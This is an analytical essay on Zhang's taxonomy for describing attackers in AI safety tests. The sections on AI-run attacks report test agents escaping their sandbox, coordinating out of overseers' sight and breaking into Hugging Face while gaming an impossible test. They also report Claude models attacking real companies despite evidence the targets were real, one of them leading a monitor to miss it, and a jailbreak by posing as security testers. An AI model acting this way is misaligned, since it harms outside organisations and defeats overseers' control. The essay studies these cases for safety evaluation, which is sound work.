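Zhang expects a common vocabulary to expose disagreements about threats without requiring developers to resolve them. For example, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that the response to AI's biological capabilities has focused on the wrong threat actors. If developers published profiles, he could point to the attributes on which he would choose a different tier. Developers could still reject his choices, and settling the matter would take evidence about real attackers.

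### The evidence from ESG ratings

Zhang's main evidence that inconsistent definitions cause problems comes from environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) studied 924 companies that six agencies had all rated, and found an average correlation of 0.54 between the agencies' ratings. Their figures match those Zhang cites.

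To find out why the agencies disagreed, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and split the disagreement into three parts. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent for each part in AI safety tests.

| Source of disagreement | Example from ESG ratings | Share | Equivalent in AI safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying and another does not | 38% | One developer specifies the attacker's money and another does not |
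| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% | Two developers represent the same novice with different recruits or tasks |
| Weight | Agencies give lobbying different importance | 6% | Two developers disagree on whether skill or money matters more |

Zhang cites the 38% of disagreement that comes from scope but leaves out the larger share that comes from measurement. A common list of attributes would mostly reduce differences in scope. Berg and colleagues found that measurement was the main source of disagreement even within the categories that agencies shared. If AI tests follow the same pattern, more than half of the disagreement could remain after every developer had adopted Zhang's vocabulary. The two biology trials with novices also suggest that measurement matters more, since their tasks probably affected the results more than their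 participants did.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) argues against standard ESG ratings, the equivalent of a common test, because they would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate and nobody would have much reason to improve. It recommends that regulators instead standardise what companies disclose, require rating agencies to be open about their methods, and develop a shared set of categories. Zhang's proposal is similar, since developers would describe their attackers in shared categories but remain free to design their own tests.

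The analogy is limited because AI developers mostly test their own models, whereas the agencies rated the same companies. Researchers could therefore calculate how far the agencies agreed, but they cannot calculate a correlation between developers' results for different models.

ESG ratings also lack an agreed definition of good performance. Credit ratings from different agencies, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default, correlate at 99%. People can agree more easily on whether an attack succeeded than on whether a company is ethical, so AI test results should diverge less than ESG ratings. However, lenders see many defaults and can check their forecasts against them, while catastrophic attacks are too rare for that.

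### Six attributes and 29 tiers

Zhang drew the attributes from RAND's definitions of attackers and from earlier work on cyberattacks, biological weapons and terrorism. The table shortens his descriptions of the tiers.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Uses AI through existing interfaces | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Makes technical breakthroughs |
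| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None | Knows the concepts and can follow protocols | Has some expertise and can plan an approach | Works and solves problems independently | Has intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity (C) | One person or a cluster of up to four | About 4–12 people with an informal leader | 12–30 people with defined roles | 30–100 people under central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
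| Operational infrastructure (I) | Public resources | Restricted resources, such as a university laboratory | Their own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | No such tier |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–50,000 | $50,000–1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

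Technical sophistication means skill with AI, while prior domain knowledge concerns the subject of the attack, such as virology or hacking. A leading virologist who only uses a chatbot's website would be S1 on the first attribute and P5 on the second. Infrastructure covers what the attacker already has, and financial capacity covers what they could still buy.

Zhang based most tiers on existing theories. The knowledge tiers, for example, draw on a model of how people progress from novice to expert and on research into tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down. The organisational tiers follow a typology of terrorist groups that another researcher had applied to 254 cases. Zhang based the money and time tiers on data about past plots and intrusions.

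**Money.** Zhang looked for clusters in what attackers had spent and checked the boundaries against current prices for computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. His main source covers 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. He also used individual cases to set the higher tiers. In 2026 dollars, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin.

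The boundaries above $50,000 therefore depend on only a few cases, and Zhang calls the top tier a preliminary attempt. The data also show what attackers spent, whereas the attribute concerns what they could have spent. An attacker who used a $75 weapon may have had thousands of dollars in the bank.

**Time.** For physical attacks, Zhang used a study of terrorism in the United States from 1980 to 2016. Only 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable dates. A quarter of those plots took up to 20 days to prepare, half took up to 95 days, and three quarters took up to 285 days. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices was shorter than the preparation for more than half of these plots, though terrorist plots in general may be a poor guide to biological ones.

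Zhang presents these quartiles as the basis for the time tiers, but none of them falls on a tier boundary. The boundaries at one week, one month and six months match the brackets in his second source, a report by the security firm Mandiant on how long intruders stay in a network before being detected. In 2025, about 42% of intrusions went undetected for up to a week, 20% for between a week and a month, 27% for between one and six months, and 12% for longer.

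Zhang acknowledges that one source measures preparation and the other measures the intrusion. The second measurement also depends on the defender. If a company catches an intruder after two days, the intrusion is recorded as two days long, even if the intruder had been willing to spend a year.

### When one attacker outranks another

The tiers can be combined in $5^5 \times 4 = 12{,}500$ ways. Zhang works through two of these profiles:

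- A radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology works alone for several months, with little money and a shared university laboratory. Zhang codes this attacker as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4].
- A group of five criminals wants a quick profit and has moderate funds but limited knowledge of its targets. Its code is [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2].

One attacker is at least as strong as another only if its tier is at least as high on every attribute. The criminal group is ahead on AI skill, organisation, infrastructure and money, but the researcher is ahead on knowledge and time, so neither outranks the other.

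Most pairs of profiles have this problem. Suppose someone picks two profiles at random. On an attribute with five tiers, the first profile is at least as high as the second in 15 of the 25 possible combinations, or 60%. On infrastructure, which has four tiers, the figure is 10 of 16, or 62.5%. The chance that the first is at least as high on all six attributes is

$$0.6^5 \times 0.625 \approx 0.049.$$

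The second profile is equally likely to be the stronger, so a reader could rank about 9.7% of pairs. The share is probably higher among real attackers, because the attributes tend to go together. Large organisations, for example, usually have more money than individuals.

Adding up the tier numbers would always give a ranking or a tie. The researcher would score 13 and the criminal group 15. The sum has the same weakness as the attack-potential score in the Common Criteria, because strength in one respect can hide weakness in another. Berg, Jay and colleagues object to ESG scores on similar grounds, since a company can treat women worse and keep the same total by treating another group better. An attacker with money can sometimes make up for ignorance of biology, for example by hiring an expert, but adding the tiers would treat money as if it always made up for ignorance.

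A tester could instead combine the two profiles into one attacker by taking the higher tier for each attribute, [S3, P3, C2, I3, F3, T4]. Filters that stopped this attacker should also stop the researcher and the group. But if the combined attacker got through, the tester wouldn't know whether the researcher or the group could have done so.

These rankings help only with claims about protection. To compare uplift, two developers would need to test the same profile. They are unlikely to pick the same one out of 12,500 unless they coordinate.

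Zhang mainly wants to help developers design tests, and the profiles are useful for this even when nobody can rank them. His two attackers require different tests, even though someone might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the science, so Zhang suggests recruiting trained scientists and testing whether the model helps them plan. The criminals lack knowledge, so he suggests testing whether the model can supply it over several sessions.

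### Coding existing definitions

The table below applies Zhang's tiers to descriptions from three developers' frameworks and to RAND's OC2, a lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. Some of the codes are debatable. The last row shows how many of the 12,500 profiles fit each description.

| Attribute | OpenAI: novice with a basic relevant technical background | Google DeepMind: low to medium resourced actor | Magic: student with three months and $1 million | RAND: OC2 |
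|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Prior domain knowledge | P2 | Blank | P2 or P3 | P3 or P4 |
| Organisational capacity | Blank | Blank | C1 | C1 |
| Operational infrastructure | Blank | Blank | Blank | I3 |
| Financial capacity | Blank | F2 or F3 | F3 or F4 | F2 |
| Time horizon | Blank | Blank | T4 | T3 or T4 |
| Blank fields | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Profiles that fit | 2,500 | 5,000 | 80 | 20 |

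Twelve of the developers' 18 fields are blank. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both describe attackers who misuse a model for biological or chemical weapons, but OpenAI specifies only the attacker's knowledge and Google DeepMind only the attacker's resources, so readers cannot compare the two on any attribute.

Technical sophistication is blank in every column, even though it is the only attribute specific to AI. RAND has a good reason to leave it out, since its levels describe thieves rather than users. Magic's student can probably run a model, but Magic doesn't say so. Among the phrases Zhang collected from the twelve frameworks, G42's come closest to filling this field, because they mention prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools that let a model act as an agent. A developer that leaves the field blank has not said whether its attacker must accept a model's refusals or can run a version without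 them. That difference mattered a great deal in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

Magic's student also has exactly $1 million, the boundary between F3 and F4. The same boundary would separate two almost identical attackers. RAND's ten professionals have up to $1 million and fit F3, but the EU code's version has up to €1 million, which falls in F4 whenever a euro is worth more than a dollar. A reader who saw only the labels F3 and F4 might think the EU had chosen a noticeably richer attacker.

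### Whether two coders would agree

A common vocabulary is useful only if different people give the same attacker the same codes. Zhang's own examples raise doubts about this, because three of the 12 codes in them do not fit his descriptions of the attackers.

| Attacker | Zhang's description | Zhang's code | Code that fits the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | "intermediate technical fluency with AI systems" | S3, which he labels "Advanced" | S2, which he labels "Intermediate" |
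| Criminal group | "rented infrastructure" | I3, for attackers who own and control their facilities | I2, or I1 if anyone can rent it |
| Researcher | Little experience beyond basic consumer interfaces | S2, for people who run their own models | S1 |

Even with corrected codes, neither attacker would rank above the other, because the researcher would still have more knowledge and time, and the group would have more money. But the correction could change the test's result, because an S1 attacker faces the developer's filters, while an S2 attacker can run a downloaded model without them. A tester who followed Zhang's code for the researcher could therefore find a serious risk that a tester who followed his description would not.

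Two examples are too few to estimate how often coders would disagree, but disagreements accumulate across six attributes. If two coders agreed on each attribute 75% of the time, and their disagreements were independent across attributes, they would agree on the whole profile only 18% of the time ($0.75^6 \approx 0.18$).

The disagreements may not be independent. Berg and colleagues found that an ESG agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others too. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Similarly, someone who thinks of an attacker as sophisticated might choose higher tiers for knowledge, money and organisation.

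Zhang checked the taxonomy himself against 13 criteria from a standard method for developing taxonomies, such as whether it is concise and whether its tiers overlap, and judged that it met them all. He has not tested whether independent coders agree when they apply it.

A proper test would need only several people to code the same few dozen descriptions independently and a researcher to calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Berg and colleagues report an alpha of 0.55 for the ESG agencies, below both the desirable 0.8 and the 0.667 minimum for tentative conclusions. If Zhang's taxonomy also scored too low, he could see which attributes caused the disagreements and define their tiers more precisely.

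### Older vocabularies

Cybersecurity already has a shared vocabulary for attackers in Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a common format that organisations use to exchange information about cyber threats. The standards body OASIS approved version 2.1 in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021).

STIX has seven levels of skill, from "none" to "strategic". Its entry on skill, *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication*, separates skill from resources, because a brilliant attacker may have few resources and an organised crime ring may back a beginner. The entry on resources, *6.2 Attack Resource Level*, has six levels, from an individual to a government. Zhang adapted the skill levels for his first attribute but does not mention the resource levels, which follow his taxonomy's principle of describing an attacker's strengths separately.

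STIX would still be a poor replacement for Zhang's taxonomy, because its skill levels concern hacking. In an early STIX vocabulary, *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, an "innovator" has deep knowledge of networks, operating systems and firmware. The scale would not record the graduate researcher's training in microbiology. STIX is also designed for sharing information about threats, and an early specification from OASIS describes attackers by their presumed intent and past behaviour, whereas an AI developer has to describe people who have not attacked anyone yet. Zhang leaves out intent, though, so his profiles can't distinguish an attacker who wants money from one who wants mass casualties.

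OASIS later set up a committee to help STIX users mean the same thing when they describe attackers. According to OASIS's *Threat Actor Context (TAC) Technical Committee*, its purpose is to help the community "have coherent conversations in the STIX language". A standard list of terms had apparently not been enough, and Zhang's tiers might need similar work after developers adopt them.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Moulange works, has a scheme for classifying actors who might misuse biology. According to Zhang, it separates individuals from groups and grades them on their ability to do AI research, train foundation models, customise existing models and do biological research. The criteria he lists do not include money or time, but they divide AI skill more finely than his own taxonomy does.

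This finer division could matter for downloadable models. Zhang puts everyone who can change a model's weights in S4, whether they fine-tune an existing model or train a new one from scratch. The Centre's scheme grades these abilities separately, so it could show that the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests was able to fine-tune a model but not to train one from scratch.

### A public registry

Zhang wants developers to use all six attributes in their safety frameworks to describe the attackers they worry about. In the report that accompanies each new model, they would explain how their tests accounted for each attribute.

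An independent body would check both documents. It would review the framework whenever the developer changed its attacker profiles, and at each major model release it would check whether the tests matched those profiles. Zhang bases this on the audits for ISO 9001, an international quality management standard, but ties the audits to new documents and models rather than a three-year cycle. He does not say who would run or pay for the body, or what would happen to a developer that failed an audit.

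The same body would keep a public registry of profiles and results, with dangerous details removed. Economists have a similar registry for randomised trials, where researchers can record their plans before they know the results. If AI developers had to register a profile before testing, they could not test several attackers and then present the most reassuring one as their original choice. They could still register a weak attacker, because Zhang's auditor would check whether the developer had described its attacker fully and followed the description, not whether it had chosen the right one.

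The registry could help outsiders notice such choices. If every developer registered novices working alone and none registered a team of experts, a regulator or a critic like Moulange would easily see the gap and could ask why.

Zhang wants the registry to show which attributes and tiers developers have covered, but it would also need to show which combinations of tiers they had tested. Five profiles could cover all 29 tiers if the first used the lowest tier on every attribute, the second used the next tier up, and so on. The registry would then show no gaps, even though developers had tested only five of the 12,500 possible attackers. None of the five would have the uneven mix of strengths found in Zhang's two examples, such as a trained microbiologist with almost no money.

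## Attackers that use AI and AI agents that attack

Zhang and RAND define attackers as people with certain skills, money and time. But in 2025 and 2026, AI did much of the work in several real attacks, and AI agents being tested broke into companies that nobody had told them to attack.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences.

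People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic describes this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

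Some outside security researchers doubted that the AI had worked so independently, and complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that defenders use to recognise an attack. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the group's requests but did not show the calculation, so outsiders could not check it.

If the estimate is right, it matters a great deal for definitions that count people. A group that does only 10 to 20% of the work would need five to ten times as many people without AI. RAND's OC3 attacker has ten professionals, so one or two people with AI might now do as much. This is a rough upper limit on the saving, because the work left to people may be the hardest part and they also spend time checking for false claims.

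### Skill with and without AI

GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group, but Anthropic warned that less experienced and less resourced groups might now be able to carry out similar attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that this has happened. A hacktivist, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims in ways that, in Anthropic's judgement, would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The report concludes that the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

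This creates a problem for any scale that ranks attackers partly by skill. If the scale describes what people can do without AI, the hacktivist may be placed in a low tier but perform like someone in a much higher one. If it describes what they can do with AI, the hacktivist moves up a tier whenever a better model comes out, and a promise to stop "moderately skilled" attackers would refer to different people each year.

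Including AI in the tier also hides some of the uplift, just as a recent baseline does. In a hypothetical example, a person has a 2% chance of success without AI, 10% with last year's models and 15% with a new model. The new model adds 13 percentage points compared with the person working without AI, but only 5 compared with a tier that already includes last year's models.

For claims about misuse, it is better to define the person's skill without AI and state separately which AI tools the baseline includes, and as of what date. Claims about theft need to cover attackers using whatever AI they can get, because a company has to stop thieves as they are today. RAND's definitions and the EU code's both allow for such attackers, but the 2024 judgements by RAND's experts about which attacks are feasible will become outdated.

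Money and time also become harder to interpret as measures of an attacker's capability. Anthropic found that criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group had stolen a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Someone else paid for their computing, so a definition based on their own budget would understate what they could do. Another intruder went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Zhang's scale puts three hours in its lowest tier for time, although this attacker was hardly among the weakest.

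AI improves some skills more than others. One of the suspected ShinyHunters operators ran a large automated system for finding stolen passwords and keys, yet left parts of his own infrastructure exposed. A more skilled attacker, a Russian espionage operator, used AI agents to rebuild its tools automatically whenever security products detected them. AI therefore seems to have made both weak and strong attackers more capable, though Anthropic's cases can't show by how much. Anthropic sees only its own users, chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, and could not observe the same attackers working without AI.

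### The break-in at Hugging Face

GTG-1002 and the ShinyHunters operators were people who decided to attack someone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a person deciding to do so. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. The agents ran on an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet.

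According to OpenAI, agents began to get past these controls on 8 July, using a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. The researchers reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent coordinated much of the work leading up to it, and some agents risked failing their own tasks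 to gather information for the others.

The agents were trying to pass a test. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI emphasises that the agents chose Hugging Face because they were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. On either account, a threat model that listed who might profit from attacking Hugging Face or want to harm it would not have included them.

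The outside investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information. They reported no important removals beyond those they noted in the text.

The agents do not fit any of RAND's levels, as the table shows. The last column is a rough judgement.

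| Part of the definition | The agents that attacked Hugging Face | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 700 | Between OC4 (100 people) and OC5 (1,000 people) |
| Time | About three days for the attack | OC1 |
| Money | None of their own; OpenAI supplied the computing | None |
| Skill | Found and exploited previously unknown flaws | OC3 or higher |
| Access | Inside OpenAI's research systems, but outside Hugging Face's | Insider for OpenAI, outsider for Hugging Face |

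The number of agents is especially hard to interpret. Seven hundred copies of two models have much the same knowledge and weaknesses, so they bring less variety than 700 people would. But they can share a discovery almost immediately, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone.

OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are limited by human attention and coordination. It also expects people to use groups of agents like these deliberately. If that happens, a definition that covers only the people in charge would leave out the agents, which would make up most of the attacker.

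### Breaches by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open by mistake.

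Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after identifying the target as real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

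These attacks mostly required little skill. According to Anthropic, the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the attacks involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. So the harm came from rare lapses over a very large number of runs. A definition that gives only an attacker's skill would omit both the rate of lapses and the number of runs.

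Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe everything they found was part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

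Anthropic based this conclusion partly on experiments that nobody could run on a human attacker. It restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In similar reruns, the internal model continued the attack most of the time, which suggested that it had originally stopped partly by luck.

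The change of explanation also affects whether the models count as attackers. If the incidents were operational failures, the remedy is to fix the test environment. If the models tend to attack systems despite good evidence that those systems are real, a safety framework should treat the models as threat actors. In July, Anthropic made that judgement about its own models based on what they had written about their beliefs, and it now says it should have been more cautious.

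### Which definitions covered a developer's own model

Most definitions in force covered the July attackers only in part. RAND's 2024 levels describe operations by people. The draft SL5 standard of 2026 treats a misaligned model as an insider, and the EU code's measures against insiders include isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves. Both mainly protect the developer's own systems and weights, but the most visible victim in the Hugging Face incident was a company other than the developer.

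OpenAI had anticipated some of the relevant abilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards as "Research Categories", meaning areas that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for them. It did track cyber abilities. A model rated High in that category needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, but only a model rated Critical also needed them during development. The break-in happened during testing, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

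Safety experts and OpenAI disagree about whether the framework already required protection against misaligned models. In February 2026, the experts argued that it did for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, and that this model had not shown such autonomy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to count as long-range autonomy. The disagreement would have been easier to settle if OpenAI had defined the term with a measure such as the number of hours a model can work without help.

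In 2025, Anthropic worried about sabotage by models of its own that could automate a junior AI researcher's work, but the models in its 2026 incidents were carrying out ordinary security exercises.

### What the developers changed

The developers could act quickly because the attackers were on their own systems. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents. A standards committee could not have written a new definition in that time, or made companies apply it.

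However, both companies were slow to recognise the attacker, even though they were running the systems. OpenAI's agents were already leaving one another messages in May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to a cyber evaluation but decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

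OpenAI's practice has changed more clearly than its definitions, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new *Preparedness Framework* was coming. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and using teams of its strongest models as attackers to test its own containment. These teams try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

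Anthropic has added tests based on its own incidents and on those of other companies. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that it does not know how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation.

Outsiders cannot tell from these revisions which company is better protected. Each company's containment might hold against its own models, but the two companies' models differ in skill and in how readily they break rules. A weak sandbox can also look strong if the model inside rarely tries to leave. The companies also use different terms for what went wrong. In both cases models persisted with a task by means that nobody had authorised, which OpenAI mainly describes as "reward hacking" and Anthropic as "biased reasoning" and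 "recklessness".

A useful definition of an AI attacker would have to specify more than the model, because much of the danger depends on how the model is run. It would also have to specify the number of copies, whether they can communicate, how long they run, what computing resources and access they have, which safeguards are on, and what instructions and surrounding software they use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

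With these details fixed, a common test would in one respect be easier to run with AI attackers than with human ones. An outside tester could use the same model, with the same instructions, against several companies' sandboxes, whereas RAND's ten professionals will differ from one red team to the next. However, a company might not lend its strongest unreleased model to test a competitor.

According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the shared standards that OpenAI has called for would first require developers to show that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. Whether monitoring is good enough depends on the model. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have caught the company's other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the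 internet as simulated.

METR may soon be able to compare the two companies more directly. It has investigated OpenAI's agents and signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's, initially for eight weeks. The Anthropic agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, while the OpenAI investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR could still describe both sets of agents in the same terms, including their number, their access, and what they did when they saw evidence that a target was real.
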